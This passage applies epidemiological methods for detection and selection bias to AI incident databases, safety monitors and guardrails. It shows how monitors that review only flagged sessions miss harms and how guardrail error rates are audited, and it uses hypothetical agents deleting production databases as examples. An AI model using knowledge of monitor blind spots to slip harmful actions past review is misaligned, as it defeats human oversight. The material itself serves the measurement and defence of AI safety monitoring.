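Hulka, Grimson and colleagues (1980), in *"Alternative" controls in a case-control study of endometrial cancer and exogenous estrogen*, tested this by comparing 256 cases with three control groups: 316 women admitted for a D&C, 224 other gynaecology patients and 321 women from the community. The D&C controls had used oestrogen more often than the other two control groups, and even more often than the cases. Among white women, long oestrogen use was associated with a higher risk of cancer when cases were compared with the gynaecology or community controls, but not with the D&C controls. Bleeding was associated with oestrogen use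 among the D&C controls, but not significantly among the cases or the gynaecology patients. Hulka and colleagues concluded that the detection bias was in the D&C controls and found no evidence of it in the cases.

Another way to test whether uneven detection explains an association is to look at cases that are hard to miss, such as advanced cancers. *Risk of localized and widespread endometrial cancer* (1985) compared 425 women with the cancer and 792 controls. Among women who had taken oestrogen for at least a year, the rate ratio was 5.2 for cancers at the two earlier stages and 3.1 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.4) for cancers at the two later stages. If extra examinations explained the whole association, it should have nearly vanished for advanced cancers. The lower figure is consistent with some extra detection of early cancers, though the two confidence intervals overlap. The risk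 also stayed higher for more than ten years after women stopped taking oestrogen, which examinations prompted by bleeding from the drug can't easily explain.

Researchers could apply the same test to AI incidents by limiting the cases to losses that no user could overlook, such as the loss of a company's whole production database. If write access is still associated with harm, uneven detection is a less likely explanation.

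### Sessions that someone would have checked anyway

Horwitz and Feinstein's controls would have been right if most of the cancers had come to light only because of bleeding from oestrogen. An AI developer who reviews some sessions more closely than others faces the same question. Suppose an automated alert sends 50% of sessions with write access and 10% of the others to a human reviewer, who recognises every harm, and suppose the alert is no more likely to fire when harm occurs. The developer could draw controls from all harmless sessions, of which 20% had write access, or only from the reviewed ones, of which 55% did. The odds ratio depends on how harms come to light:

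| | Random controls | Reviewed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Only review reveals harms | 30 | 6 |
| Every harm comes to light, reviewed or not | 6 | 1.2 |

Using reviewed controls gives the true value of 6 when harms are found only through review. But if users complain about every lost database, whether or not there is a review, using the same controls removes nearly the whole effect from the estimate.

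The developer can avoid the choice by restricting the cases to reviewed harms as well. There are 300 of these with write access and 40 without it, and comparing them with reviewed controls gives 6 however the other harms come to light. Joffe, Byrne and Colditz did something similar in *Postmenopausal hormone use, screening, and breast cancer*. Women who take hormones have more mammograms, which find more cancers. Among women without a mammogram in the previous two years, hormone users were 19.5 percentage points more likely than others to have one in the next two. The gap was 4.9 points among women with a recent mammogram, so the researchers restricted the analysis to those women. Hormone users still had 1.28 times the rate of breast cancer.

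Restriction fails if the harm itself triggers the alert. Suppose the alert fires in 90% of harmful sessions, with or without write access, but still fires in 50% of harmless sessions with write access and 10% of those without. There are then 540 reviewed cases with write access and 360 without, and the odds ratio is 1.2 again. The alert is now a common effect of write access and harm, so looking only at sessions where it fired distorts the relation between them. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins argue in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* that conditioning on a common effect underlies many apparently different selection biases.

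Likewise, both oestrogen and cancer can cause bleeding. In *Data, design and background knowledge in etiologic inference*, Robins (2001) uses causal graphs to show that whether researchers should compare women with bleeding separately depends on their assumptions about the biology. For AI, the developer has to know what triggers a review. Sessions from customers who check all of them, or a random sample, are therefore a better source of cases and controls than sessions flagged by an alert.

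### How much bias would it take?

Researchers who have only a public database can't restrict it to equally monitored sessions, but they can calculate how uneven detection would have to be to explain a result. Detection alone could produce an odds ratio of 30 if harms with write access were 30 times as likely to enter the dataset as harms without it, for instance 60% against 2%. Readers can then judge whether a gap that large is believable.

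*Risks of estrogen plus progestin therapy* addresses this question using the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial of hormone treatment. Treatment assignments became known for 44.4% of the women taking hormones, mainly because of vaginal bleeding, compared with 6.8% of those on placebo. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start but couldn't keep detection equal afterwards.

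The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, answers a similar question about confounders. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

To explain away the association between the feature and the harm, a confounder linked equally strongly to both would need a risk ratio with each at least as large as the E-value. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends the E-value for studies of AI incident databases but doesn't apply it to any data. Harm is rare in the running example, so the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. The biased odds ratio of 30 has an E-value of 59.5, and a confounder that strong is hard to imagine.

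An E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a finding, so it is a poor guide to bias from uneven detection. If write access had no effect, but 50% of incidents with write access were detected and only 10% of those without it, the odds ratio would still be 5, with an E-value of 9.5. A researcher could truthfully report that only a very strong confounder would explain the finding, even though the finding was false.

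The E-value doesn't account for this because it addresses confounders, which cause both the feature and the harm, whereas here the feature and the harm both affect entry into the dataset. Greenland, Pearl and Robins (1999), in *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research*, point out that ordinary causal diagrams describe an unselected population. Selection can add associations that the arrows in these diagrams don't represent. Louisa Smith and VanderWeele published separate bounds for selection bias in 2019. With random controls, though, a simple comparison is enough, because the ratio between the detection probabilities would have to equal the observed odds ratio for uneven detection alone to explain the association.

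### Guessing the detection probabilities, or refusing to

In probabilistic bias analysis, the analyst states which detection probabilities are plausible and how plausible each one is. A computer then draws thousands of pairs of values and corrects the odds ratio with each pair:

corrected odds ratio = observed odds ratio × (d₀ / d₁)

Here d₁ is the detection probability with write access and d₀ the probability without it. If the analyst thinks d₁ lies anywhere between 30% and 70%, and d₀ anywhere between 5% and 20%, the median corrected value is 7.5 and 95% of the values fall between 2.9 and 16. Sampling error would widen that interval.

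The result depends heavily on the analyst's opinion. An analyst who put both detection probabilities, d₁ and d₀, between 5% and 20% would get a median of 30 from the same records. The method's main benefit is that analysts must state their assumptions about detection, so others can dispute them. Reporting the uncorrected 30 amounts to assuming that d₁ and d₀ are equal, and few people who had thought about that assumption would defend it.

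Charles Manski, who co-invented the weighting method for samples like these, also developed bounds that don't depend on assumptions about which harms are missing. Srivastava and Sah suggest using these bounds for incident databases, and note that they widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. Suppose the analyst knows that 1,000 harms occurred and the dataset holds 340 of them. The risk ratio would be 96 if all 660 missing harms involved write access (960 harms with it and 40 without), and 1.7 if none did (300 with it and 700 without).

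That range is very wide, but it excludes 1, so sessions with write access must be riskier than the rest. They make up a fifth of all sessions and account for 300 recorded harms, so this holds even if all 660 missing harms occurred without write access. The two risks could be equal only if there were at least 1,500 harms in total, with at least 1,160 missing from the records. Under the mild assumption that harms with write access are at least as easy to detect as the others, the upper bound falls from 96 to 30.

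An upper bound on the number of harms is difficult to get, because a dataset provides only a lower bound. Mengesha and colleagues use recorded harms as a hard lower bound on the true number, but they acknowledge that so few harms are currently reported that this bound usually has little effect on their results. Without any upper bound on harms, the risk ratio could be anywhere from almost zero to almost infinity.

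Bounds can account for doubtful labels as well as missing records. In the Agent Incident Registry, 33% of the 380 records in which an AI system itself acted involve realised harm. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records as debatable because it was unclear whether the system had acted. Depending on how these records are classified, the share involving realised harm ranges from 27% to 42%.

### Comparing recorded harms with each other

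Some datasets record how each harm was discovered, so the analyst can stratify cases by route of discovery. The 340 cases, for example, might have come from two routes. User complaints revealed 10% of all harms, 60 with write access and 40 without. A monitor that checks only write commands revealed another 240, all with write access. Harmless sessions have no route of discovery, so the analyst compares each route's cases with the same 1,000 random controls. The complaints alone give an odds ratio of 6, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 9.2. The analyst has to leave out the monitor's cases because it could not have found a harm without write access.

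This works only if users are equally likely to complain whether or not the AI system had write access. That may not hold, because a deleted database is easier to notice than a wrong figure. If the odds ratios from two detection routes differ greatly, at least one route must detect incidents unevenly. Similar odds ratios are weaker evidence that detection is even, because both routes could favour the same harms.

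A negative-control outcome gives a more direct measure of uneven detection. It is a harm that the feature can't cause but that people would notice and report in the same way as the harm being studied. In a well-known 2006 study, Lisa Jackson and colleagues found that older Americans who had had a flu vaccine were much less likely to die than those who hadn't, even before the flu season began, when the vaccine could not yet have protected them. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated. That bias was confounding, but the same reasoning can expose uneven detection.

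For the AI agent, the negative-control outcome might be offensive replies. Suppose they occur in one session in a thousand whether or not the agent has write access, with 200 in sessions with write access and 800 in sessions without. If the dataset holds 100 of the 200 and 80 of the 800, the odds ratio for offensive replies against random controls is 5. Since write access doesn't cause offensive replies, this ratio must come from uneven detection. Dividing the observed odds ratio of 30 by 5 gives the true value of 6.

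The division assumes that detection is equally uneven for both harms. Offensive replies are a questionable choice for comparison, because write access can make lost data easier to notice without making insults easier to notice. If users with write access were only twice as likely to report an insult, the corrected odds ratio would be 15. Data lost through a hardware fault might be a better choice, since users would discover it in much the same way as data deleted by an agent.

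### Borrowing from drug safety

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many people took each drug or how many side effects went unreported. They look for combinations of drug and side effect that make up an unexpectedly large share of the reports, an approach called disproportionality analysis. One common measure is the reporting odds ratio, which needs only four counts. Applied to the agent, with write access in place of a drug, they would be:

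| | Serious damage to data or work | Offensive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Write access | 300 | 100 |
| No write access | 40 | 80 |

reporting odds ratio = (300 / 100) / (40 / 80) = 6

This equals the negative-control result because the random controls cancel out of that calculation. The reporting odds ratio in effect uses all the other reports as negative controls, so it requires neither harmless sessions nor a count of uses. If people with write access report every kind of harm five times as often as people without it, that excess also cancels out.

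Analysts often flag a combination when there are at least a few reports and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 1. Here the interval is 3.9 to 9.3, so they would flag it. A flag is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that there is a risk or how large it is. If write access also doubled the number of offensive replies, the reporting odds ratio would fall to 3 even though the damage to data had not changed.

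Publicity about one kind of harm distorts the reporting odds ratio. Suppose newspapers cover a deleted database so widely that the share of such harms entering the dataset rises from 50% to 80%. The 300 recorded cases would become 480, and the ratio would rise from 6 to 9.6 with no change in the agent. Publicity can also hide a signal. If the coverage were instead about wrong figures in reports by agents without write access, and detection of those harms rose from 10% to 40%, the 40 recorded cases would become 160 and the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5.

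Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that databases built from media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. They linked more incidents to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. A reporting odds ratio would remove the effect of a company's general fame if fame raised reports of every harm equally. It would not remove the effect of the press's particular interest in, say, suicides that involve ChatGPT. Kumar and colleagues don't support vendor rankings from their registry, partly because vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it.

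No one seems to have published reporting odds ratios for the public AI incident databases. MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical device reports, covers devices that use AI, so it may be an easier place to start.

### Counting what two lists both missed

Capture-recapture estimates how many harms nobody recorded. It began as a way to count animals: catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. With two incident databases, the overlap between them does the same job:

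N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of harms in each database, m is the number in both, and N is the estimated total. If two databases independently capture 30% and 20% of 1,000 harms, they hold 300 and 200, with about 60 in common. The formula gives 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000, although the two databases together contain only 440.

Estimating total harms from the overlap between two databases gives too low a figure when both rely on the same news sources. Suppose 1,000 harms occur but journalists cover only 400 of them, and both databases rely on the press. One database records 75% of the covered harms and the other records 50%, so they hold 300 and 200, with 150 in both. The estimate is 300 × 200 / 150 = 400, which includes only the harms the press covered and misses the other 600. Whenever being in one database makes a harm more likely to be in the other, the overlap is too large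 and the estimate too low.

Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, so a capture-recapture estimate from the two is likely to be too low. No such estimate seems to have been published, and one would be hard to interpret because duplicate entries in the OECD's monitor and missed matches between the two databases would push it up. If the analyst in the first example found only 40 of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500.

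*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied the method to AI agents' actions rather than their harms. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while a separate ledger kept the true count of actions. During each run, Theodoro shut down two relays that carried log records and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them then appeared in no log.

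When Theodoro used only the two logs that the relays carried, the 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were on average 54 actions too low. Both logs had lost records in the same outage, much as two databases both miss a harm that no journalist covers. Theodoro then compared these logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the run, and the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Another 23 runs failed timing or other checks, in most cases apparently because the laptop had gone to sleep or was running on battery. If those runs count as failures, the method succeeded in 269 of 300.

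In separate simulations, Theodoro found that the method can fail without visible signs. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final record couldn't show, only 19% of the intervals contained the true value, yet they were barely wider. Matching records by what they described, instead of by exact identifiers, reduced the success rate in one environment from 95% to 40%. Incident databases have no shared identifiers, so anyone combining them has to match records by description.

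Theodoro also tried allowing for some dependence between the lists. The analyst picks a limit, Γ, on the odds ratio between being in one list and being in the other, and multiplies the estimated number of missing items by up to Γ. In the agent logs, with a limit of 1.5, the interval contained the true value in 271 of 277 runs. In the invented newspaper example, the formula gives an estimate of 50 harms in neither database, but the true number is 650. The analyst would need a Γ of 13 to reach it, and would find no evidence in the two databases for so large a limit.

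A better second list would come from a source outside the press, such as a survey of users or a company's insurance claims. Analysts could then apply the formula to each group separately, as uneven detection requires. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) does this for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among people serving in the US military at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The correction raised the estimated yearly rate from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 among those deployed to the war and from 0.38 to 0.44 among the others. Records had missed a larger share of cases among the deployed, so the ratio between the groups rose from 1.5 to 1.7.

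For the agent, suppose a survey finds 30 harms with write access, 15 of which are already in the dataset, and 20 without it, 2 of which are. The estimated totals are 300 × 30 / 15 = 600 and 40 × 20 / 2 = 400, both correct. But the second estimate depends on only two matches. One match would raise it to 800 and lower the risk ratio to 3, while three would lower it to 267 and raise the ratio to 9.

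Incidents also differ in size. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) divides incidents into groups and estimates the number of incidents and the number of deaths that every reporting system missed. AI incident datasets would need something similar, because a record may involve one user or thousands. The missing incidents are probably smaller than the recorded ones, so multiplying their number by the average recorded size would overstate the harm.

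### When an audit makes the dataset unnecessary

In the capture-recapture formula, m / n₂ is the share of the second list's harms that the dataset had already captured, so it estimates the detection probability. The formula divides the recorded cases by this estimate, giving 300 / 0.5 and 40 / 0.1. A developer can also estimate detection probabilities by auditing randomly chosen sessions. Random selection makes the audit independent of the dataset, whereas a survey or a set of insurance claims may not be. The audit will still miss harms that reviewers don't recognise.

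Because harm is rare, the audit has to be very large. Auditing 20,000 sessions with write access would uncover about 60 harms, 30 of them already in the dataset. Auditing 100,000 sessions without it would uncover about 50, 5 of them already in the dataset. The estimated detection probabilities are therefore about 50% and 10%. Correcting for them gives an odds ratio of 6, but uncertainty in the audit alone produces a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 14. The developer could instead ignore the incident dataset and compare the audited risks directly (60 in 20,000 and 50 in 100,000), which also gives a ratio of 6, with a narrower interval of 4.1 to 8.7.

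Estimating detection probabilities this way is therefore worthwhile mainly if the developer can reuse the estimates, for example on next year's incidents or on another product with the same reporting system. The developer would need to recheck them whenever a new monitor or a burst of publicity changed what people notice.

### Ranking the remedies by the data they need

From least extra data to most, starting from a set of cases and random controls, the order is roughly:

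| Remedy | Extra data | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| E-value | None | Nobody needs to |
| Probabilistic bias analysis | Plausible ranges for the detection probabilities | Anyone who knows how the dataset's records get in |
| Manski bounds | A ceiling on the number of harms | Developers, or researchers with a good survey |
| Reporting odds ratio | Records of other harms | Most public databases |
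| Stratifying by route of discovery | How each case came to light | Database editors |
| Negative-control outcome | Records of a harm the feature can't cause | Database editors or developers |
| Equally monitored cases and controls | Which sessions someone checked, and why | Developers and their customers |
| Capture-recapture | An independent second list, matched to the first | Insurers, regulators or survey researchers |
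| Audited detection probabilities | A large random sample of checked sessions | Developers |

Outside researchers can rarely do more than calculate the reporting odds ratio, and they would ideally publish a bias analysis with it. For developers, restricting cases and controls to equally monitored sessions probably gives the most benefit for the effort, because it mostly requires recording why each session was reviewed.

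## What happens when the safety model decides which cases are labelled?

Developers often review only the sessions that an automated monitor has flagged. Reviewers label those harmful or harmless, and the unflagged sessions enter the dataset as harmless. The developer then trains the next monitor on this dataset. If the first monitor misses some kind of harm, the next one learns to classify such sessions as harmless.

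In the running example, suppose the first monitor checks only write commands, and reviewers recognise every harm they see. The reviewers find the 600 harms with write access. The other 400 enter the data as harmless, so the next monitor estimates zero risk for sessions without write access and flags none of them. Collecting another million sessions the same way would not help, because nobody would review the ones without write access.

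Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A common example is bail, where a judge has to release a defendant before the court can find out whether they will commit another crime. A guardrail that blocks sessions leaves the opposite gap from a monitor, because the developer never sees whether a blocked session would have caused harm.

### Treating unflagged sessions as unlabelled

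Unflagged sessions are unlabelled, because a few are harmful and nobody knows which. Researchers call training on such data positive-unlabelled learning. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases a patient has been diagnosed with but usually not the ones the patient doesn't have. A patient with no diabetes diagnosis may not have diabetes, or may have it but never have seen a doctor.

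The basic result comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Let x stand for a session's features, as before. Only harmful sessions can enter the records as harms, so

P(recorded | x) = P(harm | x) × P(recorded | harm, x)

If the recorded harms are a random sample of all harms, the last factor is the same number for every session. Call it c, the share of harms that people record:

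P(recorded | x) = c × P(harm | x)

A model trained to tell recorded harms from all other sessions estimates the left-hand side, and dividing its predictions by c gives the risk of harm. Suppose people record half of the harms in the example, 300 with write access and 200 without it, so c is 0.5. The model then predicts 0.15% with write access and 0.025% without it, and dividing by 0.5 gives the true risks of 0.3% and 0.05%. Even without knowing c, the developer can rank the two risks correctly and see that one is 6 times the other.

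Finding c is harder. Elkan and Noto suggest averaging the model's predictions over recorded harms that it didn't see in training. If those sessions have features that make harm certain, P(harm | x) is 1 and the prediction equals c. This worked well in their illustration, where a classifier could largely separate the two groups of points. They had labelled 20% of the positive points, and the method estimated 19.3%. It fails in the running example because write access, like most features in a developer's logs, raises a small risk without making harm certain. The average prediction over recorded harms is 0.1%, so the method would estimate c at 0.001 instead of 0.5. Dividing by that estimate would put the risk with write access at 150%.

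Bekker and Davis explain that the data alone can't show whether labels are scarce because harm is rare or because people seldom record it. One solution is to find a group of sessions that are all known to be harmful. For example, a developer might take every session after which an automatic check found the production database missing, and estimate c as the share that people had recorded as harms. But a missing database is unusually easy to notice, so this would probably overestimate c for other harms.

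### When recording depends on the features

If people record some harms more readily than others, c has to give way to a detection probability d(x) that varies with the features:

P(recorded | x) = d(x) × P(harm | x)

Bekker and Davis describe an assumption under which the model's predictions are still in the correct order, although the distances between them are wrong. The assumption is that positive examples are less likely to be labelled the more they resemble negative ones. Detection probabilities of 50% with write access and 10% without it fit this pattern. They inflate the ratio between the two risks from 6 to 30, but the model still predicts a higher risk for sessions with write access. If the probabilities were instead 5% with write access and 50% without it, the model would predict risks of 0.015% and 0.025%, which is the wrong order. The order reverses whenever incidents are more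 than six times as likely to be detected without write access as with it, because the true risk is six times as high with write access.

A developer who knows the detection probabilities can correct for them by weighting. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, reason that a recorded harm with detection probability d stands for 1/d harms, of which 1/d − 1 are hidden among the unlabelled sessions. They give the recorded harm a weight of 1/d and add a harmless copy of it with the negative weight 1 − 1/d, which cancels the hidden harms that the data wrongly counts as harmless. With detection probabilities of 50% and 10%, the calculation is:

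| | Recorded harms | Weight | Weight of harmless copy | Harms after weighting | Harmless sessions after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access | 300 | 2 | −1 | 600 | 199,700 − 300 = 199,400 |
| No write access | 40 | 10 | −9 | 400 | 799,960 − 360 = 799,600 |

Both rows now match the true numbers. *PUe* (2026) uses a variant that normalises the weights, rescaling them to a fixed total. With this variant, mistakenly halving every detection probability would not change the result, but getting the ratio between them wrong would.

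Developers seldom know these probabilities. Bekker and colleagues show that they can be estimated from the same data only if detection depends on fewer features than harm does. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a kind of session has few recorded harms because it is safe or because its harms go unnoticed. In the running example, the model has one feature and detection depends on it, so the probabilities can't be estimated from the same data. If detection depended only on the customer's language, while harm also depended on write access, the developer could split the sessions by language and estimate a separate c for each group. Each estimate would still need a further assumption, like the one about missing databases. Bekker and colleagues also offer a method that alternates between fitting the model of harm and fitting the model of detection.

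Detection may also depend on something no log contains, such as whether the user kept a backup and so never complained. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that such a dependence violates even the weaker assumption that detection depends only on observed features.

Reviewing only flagged sessions violates a more basic condition, that a harm must have some chance of being labelled. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026), which proposes a method for unevenly labelled data, assumes this of essentially all positive examples. If reviewers see only flagged sessions, an unflagged harm has no chance of being labelled, and its weight would be one divided by zero. Weighting can make a few recorded harms count for many similar ones, but it can't add a kind of harm that was never recorded.

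Reviews that find no harm are also worth keeping. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that doctors test healthy patients as well as ill ones, but may store only the positive results. A developer who stores only the reviews that found harm can't later tell which of the other sessions were reviewed.

### When hidden harms matter

When harm is rare, hidden harms among randomly chosen controls rarely matter because the sample includes so few of them. They matter more when harm is common, as in data from people who deliberately attack a model. Suppose again that 60% of attacks with some feature succeed and 10% of attacks without it do. If a random half of the successes go unrecorded and the builder counts them as failures, the success rates appear to be 30% and 5%. The odds ratio falls from 13.5 to 8.1, but the risk ratio stays at 6,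 as Elkan and Noto's result implies.

Hard negatives are a problem even when harm is rare, because builders choose them for their resemblance to incidents. Suppose a builder takes the 2,000 sessions that a model rates most suspicious, and 500 of them are harmful. If people have recorded only 250 of the harmful sessions, the builder sets those aside and uses the remaining 1,750 sessions as hard negatives. One in seven of these is an unrecorded harm. Training on these mislabelled sessions would push the next model to miss some of the harm it should catch, so someone should check hard negatives before labelling them harmless.

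*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind for a guardrail from the security company Sangfor. The developers have language models write harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. Another step then screens these requests for disguised harm, such as practical betting advice presented as academic analysis.

Hidden harms also distort tests. In the last example, 500 of the 2,000 most suspicious sessions are harmful, but a tester who relied on the records would count only 250 and conclude that the model was right half as often as it really was. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct such measurements if the share of positives among the unlabelled examples is known.

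### Why reviewing only flags hides the misses

Epidemiologists call a closely related problem verification bias. Doctors may order an invasive heart examination mainly for patients whose simpler exercise test suggests disease. Among patients who have both tests, nearly everyone with heart disease had a positive exercise test, so the exercise test seems to miss almost no cases.

Suppose a classifier in the running example gives these results:

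| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |

The safety model flags 90% of harms (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of harmless sessions (its specificity). If reviewers check every flag and nothing else, the developer sees only the flagged sessions in the top row. All 900 known harms were flagged, so the sensitivity appears to be 100%. The apparent specificity is zero because every session that reviewers confirmed as harmless was also flagged.

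The developer therefore needs reviewers to check some unflagged sessions too. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about one of the 100 harms the classifier missed. Adding these reviews to those of the flagged sessions barely helps, because the classifier would still have flagged 900 of 901 known harms, or 99.9%. That figure is too high because reviewers checked every flagged session but only about one in 95 unflagged ones.

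Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It uses the reviews to estimate the rate of harm separately among flagged and unflagged sessions, then applies each rate to all the sessions in that group:

sensitivity = F × p₁ / (F × p₁ + U × p₀)

F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged sessions, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of reviewed sessions in each group found to be harmful. In the example, F × p₁ is 900 and U × p₀ is 949,150 × 1/10,000, or about 95. The estimated sensitivity is 900/995, or about 90%.

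This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed harm. When a count of rare events is one, the 95% confidence interval for its expected value runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. Scaled up to all the unflagged sessions, this gives between 2 and 529 missed harms, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 63% to almost 100%. About a third of such audits would find no missed harm, and the estimated sensitivity would again be 100%.

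The correction also requires that, within each group, the chance of a review doesn't depend on whether harm occurred. Choosing sessions for review because users complained violates this requirement. Suppose the 10,000 reviewed sessions came from users who had complained, and 60 of the 100 missed harms were among them. The formula would then estimate about 5,700 missed harms and a sensitivity of 14%. Complaints are still useful, but the developer has to treat them as a separate group, count the 60 harms once each, and draw a random sample from the unflagged sessions that nobody complained about. If other recorded features influence which sessions people review, the developer can apply the correction separately for each combination of those features.

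Reviewers must also recognise harm equally well in flagged and unflagged reports. They often know what to look for in a flagged report, while a wrong figure in an unflagged one may look like any other figure. If they overlook half of the harms the classifier missed but none of those it flagged, the expected estimate rises to about 95%. Hiding the classifier's decision from reviewers reduces the difference in how well they recognise harm in the two groups.

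### Reviewing more of the suspicious sessions

A better audit uses the classifier's scores. Sessions that scored just below the flagging threshold are more likely to contain missed harms than sessions with very low scores, so the developer can review a larger share of them. Each harm found is then weighted by one divided by its session's chance of review. The developer has to set these chances in advance, because they can't be known if reviewers open whatever looks interesting.

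Suppose 49,150 of the unflagged sessions have middling scores and contain 95 of the 100 missed harms, while the other 900,000 have low scores and contain 5. The developer reviews 5,000 from each group, which takes no more work than before. Reviewers will find about ten harms among the middling sessions and probably none among the low-scoring ones. Each of the ten represents 9.8 harms, so the developer estimates 98 missed harms and a sensitivity of 90%. The 95% range for sensitivity, based on the middling group, is now about 83% to 95%. The ten harms are also more useful for training the next classifier than the one found in the plain random sample.

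That range assumes that the low-scoring sessions contain almost no harms, but finding none in 5,000 reviews is weak evidence for this. When a sample of n sessions contains no harms, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, which here allows up to 540 harms among the 900,000 sessions. If there were 540, the true sensitivity would be below 60%. A kind of harm that was absent from the classifier's training data could easily receive a very low score, so some reviews should always go to the sessions that look safest.

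Uber uses a second model, instead of the guardrail's own scores, to help choose which cases to check. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps customer-service agents to their intended tasks. They warn that neither the share of requests a guardrail blocks nor the share on which an old and a new version disagree is an error rate. To measure errors in real traffic, they give a stronger language model the exchange and the agent's permitted tasks, but not the guardrail's decision. Independent adjudication then settles the cases where the two models disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

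The sample of cases where the models agree matters most for harms that nobody has noticed. If the stronger model recognised 80 of the 100 missed harms in the running example, the other 20 would be among more than 900,000 sessions that both models had approved. Even if a check of 1,000 of those sessions found no harm, there could still be almost 3,000 hidden harms among them. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guardrail wrongly allows fewer than 2% of the exchanges it should block. Uber can probably measure this rate with a smaller sample than the running example needs, because its guardrail also blocks off-topic questions, which are presumably much more common than serious harm.

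### Guardrails that learn from their own incidents

Several systems published in 2026 use failures that occur during deployment to improve guardrails, with little human work. They all depend on someone or something noticing the failure first.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) has the agent check its own work. A developer writes rules in ordinary language. Each rule names a tool, a condition to look for after the agent uses that tool, and steps to limit the damage. If the agent finds the condition, it carries out those steps and then writes a new guardrail rule, which it applies to its future plans. To test the guardrail rules, Xiao and colleagues ran the same set of risky tasks three times. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0 in 100 coding tasks, and from 67 to 5 and then to 2 in 100 simulated household tasks. Because the tasks were the same each time, the results are stronger evidence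 that the rules prevent repeats than that they protect against new incidents.

In AIR's main test, people judged by hand whether an incident had occurred, so the test could reveal harms that the agent's checks missed. The checks detected 542 of 567 incidents in the coding tasks. Of the 25 they missed, 19 involved two quiet kinds of failure, biased code and programs with no instruction for unexpected input. Xiao and colleagues attribute such shortfalls not to the checks but to the agent, which often didn't produce the intended flaw. But they wrote the rules from the benchmarks' lists of risks, and every task was designed around one of those risks. A harm outside the lists would have matched no rule, and the people judging the results would probably not have been looking for it. In real use, nobody would judge every session by hand, so an incident that the check missed would also produce no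 new guardrail rule.

Sangfor's system retrains the guardrail itself. Once staff confirm that a type of harmful request is getting past the guardrail, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples of it. The system keeps every example that the current guardrail classifies wrongly or with low confidence, adds some easier ones, and trains a new version. According to Ming and colleagues, this takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the old manual process. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, all except an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor examples. For false claims about which country a territory belongs to, the guardrail's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose from 22 to 99 out of 100.

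Customers, Sangfor's own testers and published research reveal most of these threats. The system also has an alarm that could find harms nobody has reported. It measures how much each conversation differs in meaning from the ten most similar training examples, groups the most unusual conversations, and sends any group of at least 30 to staff. Ming and colleagues found that a rival system's detector missed two of their six test threats because the harmful text looked ordinary. Their own alarm improves on waiting for complaints, but it would still miss a harm that closely resembled the harmless training data or occurred only a few times. The test can't show how often that happens, because its new threats had all surfaced already and the public benchmarks that Ming and colleagues also used cover familiar harms.

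LiSA, a system from researchers at Google and Seoul National University, learns from user reports without retraining the guardrail. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, use a language model to turn reported mistakes into general rules, and add narrower rules where similar cases call for different decisions. To avoid relying on one mistaken report, LiSA applies a general rule only when the evidence for it is strong enough. It treats the rule's accuracy as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first, and updates this with each case that supports or contradicts the rule. The rule comes into use once there is a 95% probability that its accuracy exceeds 0.55. With s supporting cases and no contradictions, the accuracy that the rule exceeds with 95% probability is

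0.05^(1 / (s + 1))

This is 0.549 after four cases and 0.607 after five, so an uncontradicted rule needs five.

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three benchmarks about privacy and harmful agent behaviour. LiSA raised the average F1 score from 0.818 to 0.962. When they reversed a random 20% of the reported labels, LiSA scored 0.917. The competing method that did best with accurate reports fell from 0.936 to 0.857 when the labels were reversed.

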